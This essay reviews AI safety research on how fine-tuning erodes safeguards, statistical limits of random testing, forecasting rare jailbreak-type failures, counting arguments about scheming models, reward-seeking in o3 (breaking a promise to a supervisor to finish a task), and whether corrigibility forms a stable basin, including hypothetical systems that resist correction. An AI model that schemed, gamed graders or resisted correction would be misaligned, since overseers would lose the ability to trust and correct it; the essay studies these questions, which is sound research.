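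The paper gives the guaranteed distance as 0.01. At that distance, with p = 0.9, the formula guarantees an average score of only 0.02 if σ = 0.003, but 0.83 if σ = 0.03. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee loose and acknowledge that all the fine-tuning they measured went beyond the guaranteed distance.

The theorem's guarantee concerns the average of the noisy copies, but people normally run the fine-tuned model without noise. That model is a single point, and it can be unsafe even if nearly all the noisy copies around it are safe. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights each time the model is used.

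Because the theorem covers so little, Chen and colleagues rely on a second argument, that benign fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. Their measurements on a small model with 127 million weights count against this. Random noise of length about 56 raised the model's loss on its original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on other web text raised it to 3.51 after moving the weights a distance of only about 0.56.

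Resistance to noise still somewhat predicted resistance to fine-tuning. A model trained with noise on its weights withstood random changes much better than an ordinary model, and it also lost less when fine-tuning moved the weights far. But a model trained with a form of dropout, which disturbs the activations instead of the weights, resisted noise better than the ordinary model and still lost more when fine-tuned on the web text.

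### The narrow basin

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that all directions in weight space are alike. They defined a model's alignment direction as the difference between its weights before and after safety training, then measured how far they could move the weights in different directions before safety failed. They could move them 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one for Llama-2, 44 times as far for Qwen-2 and 67 times as far for Gemma-2. They describe the safe region as a narrow corridor and treat movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous.

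The measurements show that safety depends strongly on direction, but the corridor comes partly from the two-dimensional drawing, which shows only one of the billions of directions perpendicular to the alignment direction. Random directions are nearly all perpendicular to it too, and they are safe over long distances. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful directions had even smaller cosines with the alignment direction than random ones did (0.0006 against 0.0085), though both are within half a degree of perpendicular.

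The defence penalises any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In one set of tests it cut harmful answers from 14.8 to 3.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. A variant that penalised known harmful directions had a rate of 9.0 per cent. If the alignment direction is a single direction, however, the defence penalises nearly all movement, and harmful answers may have fallen only because fine-tuning changed the model less. Exempting a random direction instead would help to show whether the alignment direction itself matters.

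Perpendicularity can also mislead in the opposite way. Some defences keep fine-tuning updates perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calls this "false reassurance", because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path towards those directions. Under steady acceleration, the displacement grows with the square of time. If the harm grows with the square of the displacement, it grows with the fourth power of time, as the paper derives. Doubling the training then multiplies the harm by 16, so an early check can find little harm.

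According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), safety training leaves the surrounding landscape flatter by a measure of curvature, yet a few steps of fine-tuning on harmless data can still break the model's safeguards. Randomly selected examples did about as much damage as examples selected by their gradients.

### No failures in N tests

Testers often make a similar inference about inputs. They give a model N random requests, see no failures, and conclude that failures are rare and far from ordinary use. The first half of this conclusion has a sound basis. If the model fails on a share p of requests, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when

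p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If N tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 0.03 per cent, which would still allow 300,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion daily requests.

A bound on the error rate does not measure how far failures are from typical inputs. In the experiment with two concentric spheres, 20 million random tests produced no errors, which limited the error rate to about one in 7 million. A search still found errors close to typical points.

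It also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tests. Suppose one kind of request always causes a failure but makes up one in a million of the test requests. Ten thousand tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If the model is then used in a product where one request in a hundred is of this kind, it will fail 1 per cent of the time, over 30 times the limit.

Users who look for failures violate the assumption even more. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, someone who makes 10,000 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone who learns from each attempt may need far fewer. Whether a failure exists and can be found matters much more to that person than how common it is.

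### Forecasting failures that tests have missed

A pass-or-fail test also throws away information. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a request that it refuses once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, p. They computed it for each test request and converted it to a score:

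ψ = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest requests, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The forecast extends a line fitted to the ten highest scores. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 requests and one in a thousand among 1,000. −log p has then halved, so the forecast for the highest p is 3 per cent among 10,000 requests and 18 per cent among 100,000. The forecast would have indicated a risk even if every answer sampled in the tests had been harmless.

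Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability that Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information in response to any of 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are a developer's instructions to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, used requests from the same source, and included no users who adapted to the model.

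The method can fail even without an adaptive user. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. One possible cause is that the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, they set the prompts most effective at extracting it to 0.32 per cent of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, changing how the line is drawn will not correct the forecast.

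Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores on a large set of prompts fell on the line predicted from a small set. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced the error about threefold. These tests used new prompts of the same kinds as in training. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different highest scores if the deployment is large enough.

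Other researchers estimate the probability of rare failures by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a less safe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. For a given request, 500 of these samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples without a failure would only show that the probability is below 60 in 10,000.

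In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an extremely long one, then extremely long answers have a probability of one in 1,000, although no single stage measures anything rarer than one in ten. They needed as few as 200 runs of a model. But they generate the prompts by drawing random Gaussian points and converting them to nearby tokens of a second language model, and the results change with the choice of second model. They present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

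### The case for random tests

Random tests suit changes not aimed at a weakness, such as small rounding errors in the weights. Most users aren't looking for failures either, and if the test requests resemble theirs, the rule of three gives a valid limit on how often they will encounter one. A deliberate search can't provide such a limit. As Jones and colleagues note, it may find failures too rare to occur in use, or miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

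Random noise in a model's weights can disrupt a deliberate attack. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, on LLaMA2 and Vicuna. Four of the six prompts for LLaMA2 worked on the original model, but slight random changes to the weights could make them much less successful. A developer could therefore add noise to the weights before each answer, though attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on many noisy copies at once.

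## Counting arguments about the space of possible goals

Some arguments about AI concern the space of all possible minds or goals, which nobody can sample even at random. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew the space of possible minds as a large area containing a small dot that held all human minds. Anyone who imagines an AI system landing at a random place in this area will expect it to miss the dot.

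Yudkowsky used the drawing mostly for a more modest argument. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a trillion such minds, so any claim about how all minds behave has that many chances to be false. This argument requires only that the other minds are possible. Predicting which mind a developer will get also requires knowing how likely each part of the area is, which the drawing doesn't show.

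A related claim is that good values occupy a small part of the space of possible goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version that takes training into account.

### The strict and the hazy argument

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode (the stretch of time over which training rewards its behaviour), and expect that earning reward now will help it gain power later. One example is a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over all time, and which gives helpful answers so that training does not change this goal.

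Other models can earn high reward too. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it may come to want gold coins, or reward itself, or round gold objects, if coins were the only ones it ever saw. The strict counting argument compares these models with schemers:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming really is a good way to pursue it.
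3. There are therefore more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, because training might favour one kind of model regardless of the numbers:

1. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward.
2. Without a reason to think training avoids them, one should take the possibility seriously.

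Carlsmith compares the counting argument to guessing where someone ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess, but anyone who knows that the person prefers Mexican food should mostly ignore how many restaurants of each kind there are. Carlsmith's gut feeling is that a model has about a 25 per cent chance of scheming if it is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and was trained on long, varied tasks by the standard methods of the time.

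### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new data. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to memorize than to generalize.

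One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems and generalized to others. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that answer the 992 training problems correctly, only about one in 10^185,000,000 also gets more than half of the other problems right.

An inability to represent bad functions doesn't explain this, because the poisoned networks described earlier fit their training data and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope add that such networks often lie close to the ones ordinary training produces. They illustrate this with a t-SNE plot, although distances on such plots are unreliable.

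Carlsmith replied that the failure of the overfitting prediction is evidence about what training favours, but that it bears on scheming only if schemers lack the favoured property. A network that has merely memorized its data does badly on held-out examples, which is how researchers know that training rarely produces one. A schemer would do well on those examples, because it has a reason to do so there too.

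Belrose and Pope do suggest such a property. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. This tendency is some evidence against scheming, but adversarial examples show that a trained network's output can still change abruptly in response to particular small changes in the input.

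### An even spread over what?

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided up. For example, if the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

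The LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a geometric puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chord is longer whenever its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

| What one spreads evenly | Chance of a longer chord |
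|---|---|
| The two endpoints, around the circle | 1/3 |
| The midpoint's distance from the centre | 1/2 |
| The midpoint, over the area of the disc | 1/4 |

The probability that a random point in a ball lies within half the radius of the centre depends on how the point is chosen. If its distance from the centre is spread evenly, the probability is 1/2 in any dimension. If the point is instead spread evenly over a two-dimensional disc's area, the probability is 1/4, so the two answers differ by a factor of two. In a 100-dimensional ball, spreading the point evenly over the volume gives a probability of 1/2^100, or about 10^−30. A drawing of mind space has the same ambiguity, because area on the page stands for a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities, and someone has to choose the rule.

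A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure that doesn't have specific information about them built in. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that perhaps most sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, but natural selection readily produces legs. The author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the more the measure differs from how developers train real systems.

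Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, which applies only to the most fundamental causes. This principle might justify counting goals if a model had a separate "goal slot" that explained the rest of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think that models instead learn many habits suited to different situations, which people may summarise as a goal. Carlsmith agrees that a model's goals may be messy, but responds that explicit goals help explain human behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there.

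*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) draws on Belrose and Pope's work to argue that the counting argument provides essentially no evidence for scheming, and that scheming looks much less likely without it. Critics replied that refuting one argument for scheming isn't evidence against it, and asked why the probability should be low in the first place. Turner's claim covers only models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. When asked about long training on tasks that reward outcomes, Turner agreed that it could be very dangerous, and developers now do far more of it.

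### Functions, programs and weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier work Carlsmith builds on, replied that the argument should count ways of implementing a function, such as computer programs or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions themselves.

Suppose we fill a program of N bits by tossing coins, and a certain rule takes k bits to write down. The other N − k bits can be anything, so the rule's share of all programs is

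2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k)

If a straight line through 1,000 data points takes 100 bits to describe, its share is 2^−100. A program that stores the points in a table might need 10,000 bits for the table, and it can give any output on other inputs. All such programs together have a share of only 2^−10,000, however many different functions they compute. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that learning will find the line.

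A count of programs could still favour schemers. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post points out that a program whose goal can be any string takes fewer bits to specify than one whose goal must be helpfulness. If every such goal leads to good behaviour in training, the programs with arbitrary goals outnumber the helpful ones.

Belrose answered that neural networks are not random programs, and that whether more weight settings correspond to schemers is an empirical question. Critics also noted that Hubinger had once described a fully aligned model as essentially unique, which can't be true of weight settings, since so many of them compute the same function. Hubinger agreed that a measure based on real networks would be better, but said it was hard to draw conclusions about deception from one. Neither side has counted the weight settings that correspond to schemers.

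### Twenty units in a row

A very small network shows how much the measures can differ. It has 20 ReLU units in a row, each of which multiplies the previous unit's output by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero. Every weight is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and all inputs are positive.

If any weight is negative, the network outputs zero. If all 20 are positive, it multiplies the input by 1, 2, 4 or some other power of two up to 2^20. The network can therefore compute 22 different functions, and 21 of them give a nonzero output. But a random setting has only positive weights with probability

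(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

Networks with nonzero output account for 95 per cent of the functions but less than a millionth of the weight settings. The result is the same if the weights can take any value between −2 and 2, except that there are then infinitely many functions.

If we add one training example, with input 1 and desired output 1, every setting that fits it has only positive weights. Guessing weights at random until the network fitted would therefore always give a network with nonzero output. Gradient descent would almost always end at the zero function, even though that function doesn't fit the example. If any starting weight is negative, the output is zero and so is the slope for every weight, so the network never changes. In this case, neither the number of functions, nor the volume of weight settings, nor even the volume of settings that fit the data predicts the result of training.

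### What measured volumes could settle

Volumes would matter more if training resembled random sampling. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Chris Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent acts roughly as if it repeatedly drew random starting weights until a network performed as well as the trained one. This holds fairly well in some settings, but in the experiments with small image classifiers described earlier, trained networks did better than typical networks that fit the same data.

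Each local volume estimate described earlier measures the region around one trained network. Researchers could test whether scheming requires more precise weights by comparing the estimate for a network deliberately trained to scheme with that for an honest network that earns the same reward. Comparing the total volumes of scheming and honest networks isn't possible this way, because nobody has a list of all the regions where such networks lie. Even exact totals would predict the outcome of training only to the extent that training samples networks in proportion to volume.

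The choice of measure also affects how large an advantage seems. Carlsmith discusses the argument that training favors schemers because it prefers simple models and schemers can have simpler goals. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so a simpler goal saves at most roughly 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion weights, which Carlsmith considers very small. In terms of volume, however, 50 free bits multiply the number of possible settings by 2^50, or about 10^15. Planning when to scheme would also use some of a model's resources, which could cancel the saving.

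A large ratio can also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and notes that 100 training steps that each halve the remaining possibilities would be enough to remove them, in a run with millions of steps. But those steps would have to select against schemers in particular. Since the strict argument counts only models that already earn high reward, something other than reward must do this, such as a preference for models that need less reasoning than schemers do, or earlier training that shaped a model's goals before it understood its situation.

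Carlsmith also considers arguments that depend on the path training takes. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understands its situation. Or it might have a goal that doesn't quite earn full reward, and the smallest change that fixes this might turn it into a schemer. Both arguments rely partly on schemer-like goals being common. The second also requires a measure of distance between models, and it faces the difficulty that training changes weights in small steps. Each step normally has to improve the reward, and moving partway toward scheming may not do so.

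Curved low-loss paths often connect trained networks, but researchers found them by searching with both endpoints known. These results therefore don't show that training can generally find a path to whatever solutions it favours, as some people claim it can in a high-dimensional space.

### What reinforcement learning has favoured

Recent experiments measure more directly what training favours. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this teaches a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. It uses versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

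They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
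|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on style choices such as the type of quotation marks. In a separate test, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This pattern may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

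The last step of the strict argument infers that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers are more numerous. The o3 results are relevant to this step but don't settle the disagreement over it. A model that wants reward for its own sake is not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. If o3 was becoming such a model, training was moving it towards one specific goal, even though schemers can have far more goals. If it was seeking reward in order to gain something later, it was moving towards scheming. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition doesn't distinguish the two. They add that training on more varied tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score well on all of them.

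Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even when it is rare at the start.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait covaries with success. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits became more common if they were associated with high reward and less common if they were associated with low reward.

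A simplified calculation shows how this differs from counting. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a trait by 1 + a, where a is its advantage in reward. After T rounds,

odds = starting odds × (1 + a)^T

A trait with a 1 per cent advantage that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about 1,400 rounds. Starting from one in 2^100, it would take about 7,000. The number of goals that could produce the trait affects this time only through the starting odds.

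If a schemer and a model with the intended goal earn the same reward, *a* is zero and reinforcement learning leaves their relative odds unchanged in this calculation, so the outcome depends on what earlier training made likely. In practice, an update can also change traits that the reward doesn't distinguish, because the same weights affect many behaviours. To apply the framework to scheming, researchers would need to know how common scheming is at the start and whether it reduces reward, neither of which they can learn by counting possible goals.

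## The basin of attraction around corrigibility

According to counting arguments, good goals are a small target that training will probably miss. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers need only get close if the target is corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers. He reasoned that a roughly corrigible system would help developers make it more corrigible. He called the region where this works a "broad basin of attraction". This basin is defined by where a process of change ends, whereas a low-loss basin is defined by how well a network performs.

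### Christiano's claim

Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If it has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values, it will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add more. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even where its own differ. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it can still know that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

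The argument assumes that the agent can predict what its overseer would object to and that it acts on those predictions. It also assumes that the agent's remaining errors do not make it worse at either, and that the agent and overseer together can remove errors faster than new ones appear.

Christiano defends the premise about prediction by pointing out that even with a crude model of people, an agent can predict that someone who presses an off switch wants the machine to stop, and that people object to being deceived. More intelligent systems should find such predictions easier. For the premise about motivation, Christiano relies on "act-based" agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for staying in control. An agent that accepts correction only because it serves long-term values it shares with the overseer would be much more fragile, since a slight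 difference in values could make them adversaries.

On this view, developers are walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. Christiano called the post "rambling" and the argument "not at all formal", and accepted that some small changes to a mind would still make it fall off the beam. The task is to design agents whose likely successors all stay in the ravine-like part of the space.

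### What the bowl adds

The usual drawing of a basin of attraction shows a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. It adds to Christiano's argument the ideas that every system has a single distance from the target and that a system on any side of the target is pulled towards it. Even the ravine implies less, since its walls stop a walker from straying sideways but not from going the wrong way along it.

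In *On corrigibility and its basin*, Hobson (2022) defines the basin without using a distance measure, as the set of programs that human programmers can make fully corrigible by working on them. An otherwise perfectly corrigible system that shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana is well inside the basin, because its handlers can ask it about glitches and tell it to remove this one.

The size of this basin depends on the programmers' skill. For someone who can write a corrigible AI from scratch, even an empty Python terminal is in the basin. It is outside the basin for Hobson, who could not write one from there even with a week to think. The drawing of a ball rolling into a basin omits this dependence, because gravity moves the ball without anyone's skill.

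### A million ways to drift

In 2020 Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned the pull from every side. Suppose a corrigible system has a million parameters. For it to sit in a basin of attraction, something must pull it back if it drifts along the first dimension, and along the second, and so on for all million. Each added condition makes the claim less likely. Byrnes gave no probabilities, but if correction has a 0.9999 chance of working on each axis, independently of the others, the chance that it works on all of them is

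0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

For the two axes of a drawing, the same calculation gives 99.98 per cent.

Byrnes also imagined how a system might drift from corrigibility without being corrected. A corrigible system learns that its overseer cares deeply about a friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to obey the overseer except when told to harm the friend. The exception may never matter in practice, so the system seems almost perfectly corrigible. But if the overseer asks it to remove the exception, it will resist. A system can therefore be very close to the target in its everyday behaviour and have no tendency to move closer.

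Alex Turner replied that the conditions are not independent. By the same reasoning, valleys could hardly exist, because the lowest point of a valley must have zero slope in infinitely many directions. Real valleys meet all these conditions because the same geological processes shaped the ground in every direction. Turner added that the changes a system is likely to undergo probably occupy relatively few dimensions. With 100 dimensions instead of a million, the chance above would be 99 per cent. Byrnes doubted that the number was small, since each new insight could change the system in a different way.

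Rohin Shah objected that the argument proves too much. One could equally argue that no AI system will stay dangerous, because something would have to pull it back towards danger along each of a million dimensions. A long list of conditions is not an obstacle if they all hold for the same reason. For example, 1 + 1 differs from infinitely many larger numbers, but one proof covers them all. Shah thought the conditions for staying corrigible had a shared reason, because an intelligent system that wants to remain corrigible will avoid any change that would make it less so.

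Byrnes accepted that a single mechanism could correct drift in every dimension but did not think anyone had found a reliable one for corrigibility. Training provides one for predictive accuracy. Each error leads to an update that makes similar errors less likely, in any number of dimensions. Developers have no comparable measure of corrigibility to train on, because a deceptive system can take the same actions as a corrigible one. The system would have to monitor itself instead, and drift could damage that monitoring or the system's understanding of corrigibility.

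A commenter called Vaniver pointed out that the discussion had mixed the claim that a fully corrigible system stays corrigible with the claim that a partly corrigible system becomes fully corrigible. Vaniver found the second claim harder to believe, because a system need not repair different missing pieces in similar ways. Shah responded that counting dimensions is little help in predicting the changes an intelligent system chooses for itself. For example, most glasses in a house are intact even though most ways of handling a glass would break it, because people choose how to handle them.

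### What the eigenvalues show

The standard mathematics of stability was not part of this debate, but it can illustrate what each side needs. Let x be the list of a system's deviations from perfect corrigibility, one for each of n axes. While the deviations are small, one can approximate their rates of change by

dx/dt = Jx

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix J is the effect of deviation j on the growth of deviation i. The eigenvalues of J describe patterns of deviation that grow or shrink together. The system returns to x = 0 from every small deviation only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

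Checking each axis separately can't establish stability, even if a million axes all pass. Suppose two deviations each shrink at rate 1 on their own, but each also makes the other grow at rate 2. The diagonal entries of J are −1 and the off-diagonal entries are 2, so the eigenvalues are −3 and 1. When the two deviations are equal, they grow together at rate 1.

A single positive eigenvalue is also hard to notice in high dimensions. Suppose deviations shrink at rate 1 along 999,999 perpendicular directions and grow at rate 1 along one. A random deviation has only about a thousandth of its length in the growing direction, so it shrinks to about 4.5 per cent of its original length before it starts to grow. Anyone who watched only the shrinking would conclude that the system was correcting itself. In two dimensions, with one direction of each kind, a deviation split equally between them would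 grow from the beginning.

The ecologist Robert May calculated in 1972 when a large system with random interactions is stable. In May's model, x measures how far the population of each species is from equilibrium. Each species returns to equilibrium at rate d on its own, and the species also affect one another through random coefficients with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For large n, the system is almost certainly stable if

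σ√n < d

and almost certainly unstable if σ√n is greater than d. If only a share C of the possible interactions exist, nC takes the place of n.

The condition arises because the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√n in the complex plane, centred on −d. With σ = 0.01 and d = 1, a system of 100 variables is stable because the radius is only 0.1. With a million variables the radius is 10, and about 44 per cent of the eigenvalues have positive real parts. Adding dimensions can therefore destabilise a system, as Byrnes argued. But the signs of the real parts are not independent. Raising d from 1 to 11 shifts the whole disc to the left and gives every eigenvalue a negative real part. A shared mechanism of the kind Shah described would have the same effect.

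The result also depends on how the interactions are arranged:

| Interactions among a million deviations | Rate of self-correction, d | Largest real part | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, σ = 0.01 | 1 | 9 | Can grow |
| Random, σ = 0.01 | 11 | −1 | Shrink |
| Random, σ = 0.01, only within groups of 100 | 1 | about −0.9 | Shrink |
| Each effect matched by an equal and opposite one | 1 | −1 | Shrink |
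| Each deviation promotes every other, at rate 0.00001 | 1 | 9 | Can grow |

May noted that arranging interactions in blocks makes a system more stable, as in the third row. Turner's suggestion about likely changes has a similar effect, as long as changes in the likely directions do not cause changes in the other directions.

In the last row, each interaction is only a thousandth of the typical size in the first row, but all of them push the same way. Their effects add up along the direction in which all the deviations increase together. Something like this could happen if every flaw slightly weakened a system's willingness to accept correction, because correcting any of the flaws depends on that willingness.

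Eigenvalues show whether a basin exists but not how broad it is. Suppose a system is pulled back toward the target only when it is within a distance R. A drift of 0.002R along any one axis looks negligible, but if the system drifts that far along each of a million perpendicular axes, it ends up 0.002R × √1,000,000 = 2R from the target, well outside the basin.

### Thick in some directions, thin in others

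A corrigible system moves towards what its overseers want, and they may want the wrong things. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises this problem, with examples such as people who put too much weight on a contemporary ideology or who prefer advisers who agree with them. An overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose values may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values, if true values exist.

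A good outcome would seem to require a broad basin around human values as well as around corrigibility. But then an AI that learned human values directly could also start slightly wrong and end up right, and corrigibility would lose one of the main advantages Christiano claimed for it.

One commenter guessed that the basin is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions", and that it is broad if people are careful. Careful people might build a system that searches for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its current best idea of what counts as a mistake. If it started close enough, it could remove mistakes faster than it made them. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, and estimated that fewer than three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions as they relate to AI risk.

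Another reply was that corrigibility at least helps prevent wrong preferences from becoming permanent. Dai was not convinced, because overseers who dislike hearing counterarguments could make their mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI too. If an AI had instead learned the overseers' values explicitly, people might be able to inspect those values and notice the problem.

The danger from the thin dimensions depends on what causes the errors. If 100 out of a million dimensions are thin, a random error has only about 1 per cent of its length in them, so the basin would withstand fairly large random errors. An error that consistently points in a thin direction has its full length there. Overseers who always choose agreeable advisers would produce errors of this kind.

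### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024 Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. A system that has another goal, such as curing a disease, has a reason to resist changes that would interfere with that goal. Harms also argued that getting the goal slightly wrong would be less dangerous when aiming for corrigibility than when aiming for human values. A system with slightly wrong values may defend them, but the creators of an almost corrigible system can keep improving it because it doesn't resist modification.

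Harms later found a serious error, a single misplaced term, in the formula meant to define this goal. The formula rewarded good outcomes in an imagined case where a person's choices and actual values differ, and subtracted the value of outcomes in the normal case where they match. A system could therefore raise its score by making the normal case as bad as possible, which would include becoming incorrigible. According to Harms, none of the other researchers who read the proposal seemed to notice the error.

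Harms still favours corrigibility as a single goal but now thinks that the basin metaphor hides how brittle the process may be. A system's behaviour may be close to corrigible even though no small change to its weights would bring it closer. Improving it further might require a different architecture. Conversely, harmful fine-tuning can remove a language model's safeguards while hardly changing its weights. The metaphor cannot represent either case because it doesn't distinguish distance in behaviour from distance in weights.

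### A ship tested on a lake

Harms credits Jeremy Gillen with the point about brittleness. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, work out its cause and fix it. A corrigible system lets them keep doing this, but they still have to find the problems. Once they have fixed every problem their tests can detect, the process runs out of "fuel", although flaws that appear only in new conditions may remain.

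Gillen compares this to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but testing it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling. Most of the work is estimating what the tests can't reproduce, such as the stress of large waves on rusted bolts, and strengthening the design to allow for it. Fixing only the problems found on the lake would not make the ship fit for the ocean.

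The storm corresponds to an AI system that has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about why it does what it does. Gillen uses people to illustrate the flaws this could expose. Someone may closely examine the habits that please their parents and teachers, and then drop them. Someone who acts well by imagining a mentor's approval may stop consulting the mentor once they know more than the mentor. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because developers can train a system not to show a bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed its cause.

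In the bowl, the ball is pulled towards the centre wherever it is. In Gillen's account, much of the pull comes from developers correcting errors, and they can correct only the errors they can detect. Suppose a system has 1,000 equal and independent flaws, and tests can detect 900 of them. After the developers fix all 900, the system passes every test, but its distance from the target is still √(100/1,000), or 32 per cent, of the original distance. A more accurate drawing would be flat in the 100 directions that correspond to the undetected flaws, because nothing there moves the ball towards the centre.

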